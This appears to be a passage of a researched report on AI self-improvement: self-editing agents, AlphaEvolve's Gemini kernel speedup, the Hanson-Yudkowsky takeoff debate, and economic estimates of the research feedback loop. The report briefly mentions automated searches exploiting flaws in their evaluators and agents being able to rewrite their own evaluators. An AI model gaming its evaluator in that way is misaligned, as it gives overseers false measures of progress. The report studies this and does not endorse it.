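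The eight-day run was not recursive in the strict sense, because the hand-tuned agent that drove the outer loop stayed fixed throughout and rewrote a different agent. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) excludes an earlier system from self-improvement on the same grounds, because its meta-agent improved another agent and not itself. Srikanth and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Under the definitions used in this report, the gains from such a loop are inherited gains.

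The researchers ran the strict test separately and called it the ignition test. They put the evolved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the hand-tuned agent in the same role. Both started from the same inner agent and had 50 steps, and the researchers repeated each run three times. The evolved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780 and the hand-tuned agent with 0.782.

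The evolved improver did reach its final level after about 20 steps, against about 40 for the other. If that difference held up, it would be the most important result in the paper. But each improver had only three runs, so the researchers call the test inconclusive, and they say that enough runs to settle it would be too expensive. The final grades may also be a poor measure of the improvers. The main run ended at almost the same level, 0.778, so perhaps no harness around this model can score much above 0.78 on this benchmark. In that case, even a much better improver could not finish far ahead.

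A harness may add less when the model is better. On the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the evolved harness and a larger budget, more than the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored with the starting harness (1796). But on the machine-learning competitions, the evolved harness gave Fable 5 no measurable benefit.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a smaller project, a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and procedures, subject to checks on performance and cost. It reports four new results in quantum information, out of fourteen problems that together cost about $180 in model usage. But the agent's one attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself failed the cost check, and Ganesan is unusually frank that his own changes to the harness were decisive for several of the results.

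### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

None of these systems changed a model's weights, but AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, Google's frontier model, which is the clearest case of an inherited gain. Training Gemini requires multiplying very large matrices, and the kernel that does this cuts them into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. Novikov and colleagues collected shapes from real use, had AlphaEvolve evolve a new rule on half of them, and tested it on the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, while such work had taken engineers months.

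The improvement was narrow. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so to save 1% of the total it must have taken up roughly 5% of the training run. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only that 5%. The saving came entirely from running the same calculation more efficiently, with no change to the learning algorithm.

Every later training run that uses the kernel gets the same saving. For the gain to be recursive, it would also have to make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one. This could happen because the saved compute can go into training a better Gemini, and AlphaEvolve's ablations suggest that a better model proposes better changes. But the effect of this one discovery must be tiny. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for transformers, 1% more compute removes about 0.1% of the avoidable loss. Newer versions of Gemini have also improved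 for many other reasons, so a better AlphaEvolve in later years would not by itself show that the loop was responsible. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that one turn of the loop takes months.

The self-editing agents have a faster loop, with each cycle taking hours or days, but their model never changes, and people choose the evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu find that nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded in this way, with a fixed outside standard for what counts as better. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) write in *Who evaluates the evaluator* that such systems tend to improve for a while and then plateau at a level that depends on how good the system is and how well its builders measure improvement. To show sustained acceleration in AI research, a system would have to use its own discoveries to train a new model and put that model in charge of the next round.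 The new model would have to beat its predecessor in that round on an equal budget, and the process would have to succeed several times in a row. None of these projects has yet completed even one such cycle.

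## Is blind search a fair guide to AI systems that do research?

None of the self-editing programs or the searches before them set off a takeoff. Whether this is a reason to expect none from AI research agents depends on how closely the agents resemble the older searches. Predicting a new case from a set of past ones, called a reference class, works best when the new case is much like the old ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of Christmas shopping, where people predict when they will finish more accurately if they recall last year's date than if they imagine this year's trips in detail.

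The choice of reference class can decide a forecast about self-improving AI. Suppose a forecaster counts 20 automated searches since 1990, none of which led to a takeoff. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next search a 1 in 22 chance. Other people have used other classes and reached very different answers. The economist Robin Hanson counted four major accelerations in the history of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that after the next one, output would double every week to month. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. One online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky argues that when everyone finds a different class obvious, the new case is probably too different from all of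 the old ones.

### The dispute over EURISKO

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the likelihood of a sudden takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011, as Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Lenat's EURISKO was one of the cases they disagreed about.

Yudkowsky's *Recursion Magic* (2008) points out that EURISKO could change even the rules it used for changing other rules. In his view this made it more recursive than human beings or natural selection, yet it still stalled. He thought it stalled because its changes were either blind or produced by simple procedures. It lacked what he called "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search space. If he was right, EURISKO's failure is evidence about self-modification in programs that understand very little, but only weak evidence about programs that understand as much as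 a researcher does.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found plausible. Lenat blamed a lack of knowledge, which was why he began Cyc, and he thought researchers overrate program design. Hanson thought this made an explosion less likely, because a program that rewrites its own design would be improving the less important part.

Language models have since provided a partial test. They learned from ordinary text much of the common-sense knowledge that Lenat meant to enter by hand, and they make far better changes to code than random mutation does. A lack of knowledge probably held EURISKO back, which fits both explanations. But the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors use a language model to rewrite their own code, and they have not achieved runaway self-improvement either, so knowledge cannot have been the only thing missing. Yudkowsky could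 fairly reply that these programs cannot change the model that proposes their edits, and that the model is still worse at research than the people who built it.

### Regularities and their causes

By 2013, Yudkowsky had traced the dispute to a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted people to use concepts that had already worked on familiar cases, because it is too easy to invent theories about things nobody can check. Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, published by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, to argue that a regularity can hold for a long time and still break when its causes change. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped doing so to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect more inflation, and the trade-off shifted.

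Yudkowsky conceded that causal models are hard to fit to limited data and his own gave only vague predictions. Still, causal modeling suits algorithm search well because the causes are fairly easy to see. We can look at what held the older searches back and check whether research agents have the same problems.

### The proposer and the experiment

Some of these problems come from the proposer, the part of a search that decides what to try. Others come from the experiment that scores each attempt, and these remain no matter who or what proposed it.

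| Problem in the older searches | Where it comes from | Do research agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all random changes were useless | Proposer | Much less |
| A failed run gave a low score and no explanation | Proposer | Less, at least when the code is at fault |
| One search's lessons did not help the next | Proposer | Less |
| People fixed the search space | Proposer | Often, in practice |
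| People wrote the evaluator | Both | Usually |
| The top score was partly luck | Both | Yes, but good proposals reduce it |
| Each score required a training run | Experiment | Yes |
| Small tests misjudged methods for large models | Experiment | Yes |

Critics of the comparison have good evidence that AI agents differ from blind search in how they propose programs. AutoML-Zero searched trillions of programs to find techniques that an agent already knows. A mutation that crashes a program just scores badly, whereas an agent can read the error message and fix the fault, as Weco's system did when its scoring script broke. The meta agents in *Hyperagents* also carried useful habits, such as keeping records, over to a new kind of task, which a fixed mutation rule cannot do.

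The search space is harder to judge. An agent writes ordinary code, so it can express any learning algorithm that a computer can run and avoids the kind of limit that kept AutoML-Zero from reaching convolution. But it still has time to try only a tiny fraction of the programs it could write. Cao and Yang propose that a new concept extends a search only if it shortens the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition and brings at least one task within a search budget that was previously too small.

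For example, suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 12 steps, with 10 operations to choose from at each step. That makes 10¹² possible programs. If the search defines a new operation that replaces five of the steps, the solution takes 8 steps with 11 possible operations at each. That makes about 214 million possible programs, roughly 4,700 times fewer.

Some programs already change their own search space in a limited way. DreamCoder, which Cao and Yang discuss, finds pieces of code that recur in its solutions and turns them into functions that it uses on later tasks. But people choose its programming language, tasks and evaluator. People also made most of the useful changes to the search space in the searches guided by language models, though an agent could in principle make such changes itself.

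An agent can also rewrite an evaluator as easily as any other code. But a system that changes its own evaluator needs another standard to tell whether the change was an improvement, and people have nearly always supplied that standard.

Defenders of the comparison can argue that a good idea for training a large model still needs a training run to confirm it, and that the run takes just as long when the idea comes from an agent. Suppose an agent needs only 100 tests where a blind search needed 10,000. If each of the agent's tests has to be 58 times as large, like the full-size test in the search by Liu, An and colleagues, the agent still uses 58% as much compute as the blind search did. The agent can save some of that compute by choosing more informative tests, such as short runs at several model sizes, but human researchers already do that.

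Better proposals do help with random noise. Suppose a test passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of useless ones. If one candidate in 1,000 is good, about 98% of those that pass are useless, but if one in five is good, only 20% are. A pass on the same test is therefore much more reliable for the agent than for a blind search.

Better proposals don't protect against a consistent bias in small tests. If short runs favour learning rates that are too small, an agent that trusts those runs will choose such rates, just as blind search would. Unlike blind search, though, the agent can learn about the bias from published research and correct for it. The older record is a poor guide to how many candidates an agent has to try, but a much better guide to the compute needed to confirm a good one and to how often small tests give misleading results.

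### Compilers, self-play and human research

Ordinary research tools, such as compilers, are the most modest alternative to blind search as a reference class. An optimizing compiler speeds up a program while translating it into machine code. *Recursion Magic* considers what happens when such a compiler compiles its own source code. Normally the result is the same compiler running faster, and a second pass changes nothing. But suppose the compiler usually runs out of time before it has tried every optimization, so a faster version can try more of them. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the new version does 20% more optimizing, and the compiler it produces is 24% faster than the original. The next is 24.8% faster, and the series levels off at 25%.

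AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time looks like a gain of this type. Hanson would expect most gains to be similarly narrow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most of the value in tools comes from more specific ones, and that innovation in intelligence should be no different. The comparison with compilers is limited, though, because a compiler only compiles, while the range of research work that agents can do has been growing.

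Programs that learned board games by playing against themselves suggest a much faster rise in ability. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) discusses DeepMind's Go program, which used no human games and became superhuman after three days of self-play. AlphaGo Zero looked ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked without looking ahead, then trained the network to pick those moves directly. The improved network made the next round of lookahead more effective. Yudkowsky thought the result supported his side of the debate, partly because a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple system. Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence about what broad intelligence requires.

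The loop in AlphaGo Zero was real, but it depended on the rules of Go, which give an exact result at the end of every game. Nobody has a test of learning algorithms that is both exact and quick. The program also improved only at Go, using a fixed learning algorithm that people had written.

Yudkowsky notes that even in games, a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in playing strength. Better programs made a larger difference. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, while doing about a fifth as much arithmetic per second. A player with that lead can expect to take about 95% of the points. If self-play is the right comparison for research agents, they should improve fastest where a test is exact and quick, as when they speed up training code.

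Human research is the closest comparison, because people also read the literature, work out why experiments failed and have to pay for the next one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) covered a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and progress has stayed exponential only because research effort has kept growing.

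Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word, since the result depends on measuring progress proportionally. If chip density has doubled 20 times, the next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors to a given area as the first did, with 18 times as many researchers. For self-improvement, though, proportional progress is the relevant measure. A method that halves the compute needed for training lets the next search do twice as much training with the same compute, however efficient training already was.

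Harder ideas don't by themselves rule out an explosion. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who run on the computers they design. If they take 18 months to double the speed of computers, they then work twice as fast and need 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5, and so on, so the infinite series finishes in 36 months. He did not believe the figures, but he did expect research to speed up. If the work needed per doubling rises 18-fold over 20 doublings, or about 16% each time, the series still finishes in about 43 months, because doubling the researchers' speed more than makes up for 16% more work. The calculation leaves out everything that does not speed up with the researchers, such as building a chip factory or, in AI research, waiting for a long training run.

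### Agents on unpublished research questions

Open-ended research is a good test of these comparisons because the researcher also has to decide what would count as an answer. If agents are like compilers, they should help with the engineering and little else, but if they are like human researchers, they should produce results that specialists find worth publishing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model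 usage, GPU time and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the engineering had gone well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 people surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

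The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the alarm project, the agent tested six approaches on data with artificial changes and discarded them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, although it had about 110 hours left and in the end used less than half of its model budget. One reviewer called this inference "a huge leap". In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in either project, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

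These agents failed in almost the opposite way to blind searches, which try enormous numbers of candidates. The agents tried a handful of ideas and gave up too soon. But weak tests caused much of the failure in both cases, since a poor proxy can reject a good idea as easily as it can favour a bad one. The agents chose their own tests and had the resources for better ones. They were weak at designing experiments and recovering from failed ideas, which are among the abilities that should distinguish a research agent from a blind search.

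A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems. This agent did find a dataset with real changes, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had tested its ideas properly. The first agent's software therefore probably didn't cause the failures.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. No person attempted the same questions in six days, and a good researcher might also have failed to produce an acceptable paper in that time. Stronger models have come out since, including Opus 5.5, which beat a human-built recipe for pre-training.

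Earlier projects had reported more success. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. A major conference on language research accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence, because reviewing is noisy and developers do not have to report rejections. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

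The better evidence of success comes from tasks with a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which parallel agents did better than people, in a limited comparison, at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They also cite a May 2026 report from the company Prime Intellect that agents had beaten its human baseline on the nanoGPT speedrun. A year earlier, agents had struggled to reproduce known records on that task.

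The right comparison therefore seems to depend on the task. Where people have already built a reliable automatic score, agents can compete with human researchers, and self-play is a reasonable if optimistic comparison. On open questions, the agents of mid-2026 were closer to very capable research tools. It is uncertain how much this limitation slows AI progress, because that depends on how much of frontier development is open-ended research rather than improving well-defined scores, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know.

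## How strong is the feedback loop likely to be?

No single system has yet completed the full self-improvement loop, but a weaker loop already operates across whole companies, where models help people do the research that leads to better models. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests this weaker loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for self-sustaining acceleration. The data are so poor that the true figure could be far lower, or already above the threshold.

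### Gains that lead to further gains

Suppose a discovery improves AI by 1%, and the improved AI helps researchers find a further gain 0.3 times as large. That gain leads to another, again 0.3 times as large, and so on. The total is 1% + 0.3% + 0.09% + …, or about 1.4%. In general, an initial gain g adds up to

total gain = g / (1 − f)

where f is the loop gain, the size of each round's improvement divided by the size of the one before. The self-compiling compiler in *Recursion Magic* levels off at 25% for this reason, with g = 20% and f = 0.2.

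The formula works only if f is below 1. At f = 1, every round adds as much as the first, and above 1, each round adds more than the last. When f is close to 1, the difference takes a while to appear. If the first round gives a gain of 1%, the total gain after ten rounds is 6.5% if f is 0.9 and 16% if f is 1.1.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar quantity, the reproduction number, with the same threshold. Like Sunehag, he warns that fast progress does not show that a system has crossed the threshold. He adds that a loop can cross it before anyone can see progress accelerate.

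### Returns to research

Two opposing effects determine f. Better AI can do more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. Economists summarise the second effect with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If A is efficiency and R is all the research done so far, then

A = R^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

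| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1. Under these assumptions, one doubling of efficiency doubles the research input, which produces r further doublings of efficiency, so f equals r.

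Even if r is above 1, takeoff could be gradual. At r = 1.07, the first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take 99 months, compared with 120 at a constant pace of one doubling a year. Infinitely many doublings would take more than 22 years at r = 1.07 and 41 months at r = 2, though physical limits would stop the doublings well before that number in both cases.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is 1.

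In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared efficiency trends in several areas with growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a network at a constant level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r at 1.2 for computer vision. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at 0.83 for chess programs in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

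Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, collected these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and added his own. He measured efficiency by the compute needed to run a trained model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Efficiency by this measure grew about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

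| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

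Most of these ranges include 1, so the estimates cannot show whether the loop would accelerate. They also depend on what counts as research input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use figures for an AI laboratory in which efficiency tripled each year, staff grew 2.3-fold and research compute 3.7-fold. With these figures, r is about 1.3 if staff are the only input, but about 0.96 if compute makes up two-thirds of the input.

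Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and no other work can substitute for it, moving every researcher to that tenth speeds up research at most tenfold, however many AI researchers the company runs. In his simulations, which drew each uncertain quantity from the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases, a figure he warns against treating as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than all the other uncertainties combined. The need for compute to run experiments, which his model leaves out, could make the loop considerably weaker.

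### Fixed compute for experiments

A simple way to include the training runs that AI researchers need for testing their ideas is to write

research input = L^α × K^(1−α)

where L is research labour (human or AI), K is compute for experiments, and α is labour's share of research spending. If efficiency doubles and K stays fixed, labour doubles but research input grows only by a factor of 2^α. The loop gain is then rα instead of r, and growth accelerates only if rα exceeds 1.

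The right value of α is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, from American data on R&D in general, so r has to exceed 1.43. AI laboratories spend a much larger share of their budgets on computers than that data reflects. If labour's share is one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's laboratory figures, r has to exceed 3, and no central estimate in the table comes close. Ho and Whitfill's own r of 0.96 gives a loop gain of only 0.32.

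This formula also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, and the formula sets it to 1. Labour and compute are good substitutes when σ is above 1. When it is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and lorries, and extra labour soon becomes useless without more compute. The table shows research input for a fixed amount of compute when labour and compute start out equally important.

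| Research labour | Complements (σ = 0.5) | σ = 1 | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the first column is right, even a limitless supply of AI researchers would only double the research input, and the process would saturate.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

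Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably substitutes.

In their first model, which counts raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. With σ at that value, an explosion would be possible if r exceeds 1.

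Whitfill and Wu's second model counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The largest models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers could set it off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

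Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, with many wages and prices filled in by educated guesses. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI split its compute between research and training, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments per company constant in their data, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second result. The ratio may also be wrong. They set research compute at a third of training compute, but according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

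### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Eth and Davidson have a good reply to the compute objection. Algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments more efficient too, so a fixed stock of computers can support more of them over time. In the formula, doubling efficiency would then double both L and effective K, so research input would also double and the condition would go back to r > 1.

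The reply works only if experiments can stay small. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has enough compute for 100 tests at 1% of its final run's compute each, discovers how to reach any given performance with half the compute. If a test only has to reach the same performance as before, the company can now run 200. But if a test still has to use 1% of the final run's compute to reveal gains that depend on scale, the company can still run only 100. Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote that better algorithms increase the effective compute for research and for training in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-scale experiments does not change.

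Automated researchers could still relieve the bottleneck by learning to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. If tests at 0.1% of the final compute became as informative as tests at 1%, the company could run ten times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu's analysis of intelligence explosions assumes that this skill stays fixed. That may be too pessimistic, since the systems are supposed to match the best human researchers.

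The second obstacle Eth and Davidson list is training time. Each new generation of models can take months to train, though they think developers could gradually shorten the runs. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast any acceleration can be. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between generations, a small gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per generation, or 2.25-fold per year, no matter how many researchers and computers a company adds.

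### From better models to more research

All these calculations start from the assumption that AI already does the research, or they estimate how soon it will. Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and eight co-authors tried to measure the loop as it stands in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They follow a gain through three steps and multiply the strengths of the steps:

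loop gain = (research effort → efficiency) × (efficiency → capability) × (capability → research effort)

The first step uses r = 1, because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

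The last step is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point. The loop gain is therefore about 0.56, so an initial gain of 1% would eventually become 2.3%.

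Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a loop gain of 0.14 to 0.28. Even a fourfold gain for staff would not quadruple research effort, because experiments also need compute. If labour is a third of the input, research effort would rise only 1.6-fold, and the loop gain would be about 0.19.

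The calculation could also underestimate the feedback, because it averages over 16 points and models probably became useful for research mainly towards the end. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each would add about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

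A feedback loop that gets stronger can later weaken. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. Once it has picked those clean, its contribution falls, unless a better robot can reach higher. The loop can also weaken when a part of the work that AI cannot improve becomes a bottleneck.

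Estimates for one company may also miss gains that pass between companies. Suppose two laboratories in Burtsev's model each have a loop gain of 0.6 from their own improvements and a further 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a loop gain of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. Published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs carry improvements between companies.

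### How findings about search affect the estimates

The history of automated search supplies evidence about nearly every quantity in these models, though seldom a number.

| Finding | Quantity it bears on | Effect on the estimated loop |
|---|---|---|
| Random architectures did almost as well as searched ones | Returns to research, r | Weaker |
| Language models cut the candidates needed from trillions to thousands | Substitution of labour for compute, σ | Stronger |
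| Every candidate still needs a training run | Labour's share, α | Weaker |
| The transformer's advantage grew with scale | Whether experiments can stay small | Weaker |
| Gains from ten-minute tests helped a one-hour run | Whether experiments can stay small | Stronger |
| AlphaEvolve did worse with a smaller language model | Capability → research effort | Stronger |
| Weco's evolved improver finished level with the hand-tuned one | Capability → research effort | Weaker, but inconclusive |
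| AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Size of a first gain, g | None on f |
| Searches exploited flaws in their evaluators | Share of measured gains that are real | Weaker |

The architecture result is weak evidence about r for AI research as a whole, because researchers who exhaust one narrow search space can move to another. The evidence about how much compute tests need comes from many kinds of search, so it applies more broadly. The record therefore counts most strongly against models that leave out experimental compute, including Tadepalli's and the simple condition r > 1.

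The evidence for better proposals comes mostly from tasks with quick, automatic scores. The loop is therefore probably strongest in work such as speeding up code, where hardware limits the gains.

### What the companies measure

AI companies have better data than outside economists, but most of what they publish is about how much work AI does, not how much sooner better models arrive as a result.

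In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, as measured by its R&D Automation Index, up from under 1% in February. Its researchers sorted model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual ratings, and it used its own models to make those ratings.

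A share of 26% could have a fairly small effect on the pace of research. Suppose these tasks took no staff time and the staff moved to the other 74% of the work. If the company needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, its staff would get about 35% more done. If labour is a third of research input, that means about 11% more research. The effect would be larger if AI also made it worthwhile to do more of the automated tasks than people did before.

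*RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code in 2026 and that code output per person had risen eightfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can write long programs for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. The quality of research decisions is a better measure. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the test does not show how much the model sped up the company's research.

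OpenAI has published figures on inputs to its research. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a blogger, reproduced an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

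Researchers would probably not use so much AI if it did not help them, so these figures suggest that AI capability is adding more to research effort than it used to. But they also mean that research input is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If efficiency growth does not speed up to match, r is lower than their estimate of 1.

### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind, unusually, has published a measure of results. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The finding draws on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of code changes handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April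 to 11.9% in September. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone wrong in training.

The report also tracks Gemini's progress on an index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence against acceleration, since a few months of data could easily fail to confirm a real 30% speedup. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

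Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times on 30 November. He attributed faster model development and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement (Mint, 2026), and said people would continue to oversee the process (Mathur, 2026). Neither account includes a measurement of the effect.

The two statements are mostly compatible. The report's figures for delegated work end in September, and Google had released three more models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, by the time of the interview. The statements may also rely on different definitions of "recursive self-improvement". METR points out that some people use the term for any feedback from models to their successors, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. With a loop gain of 0.3, models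 would make every research gain about 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be. A laboratory head could fairly credit them with faster progress, although the loop would be far too weak to sustain an acceleration.

The report attributes Argon's improvement to money and computers, while Kavukcuoglu, if he meant to include it, attributes it to self-improvement. An index of test scores cannot show which explanation is right, because either cause would raise it. For the period up to September, the report is the better evidence, since it at least compares results before and after agents became common. Google has published no comparable measurement to support its claim about the models released since then.
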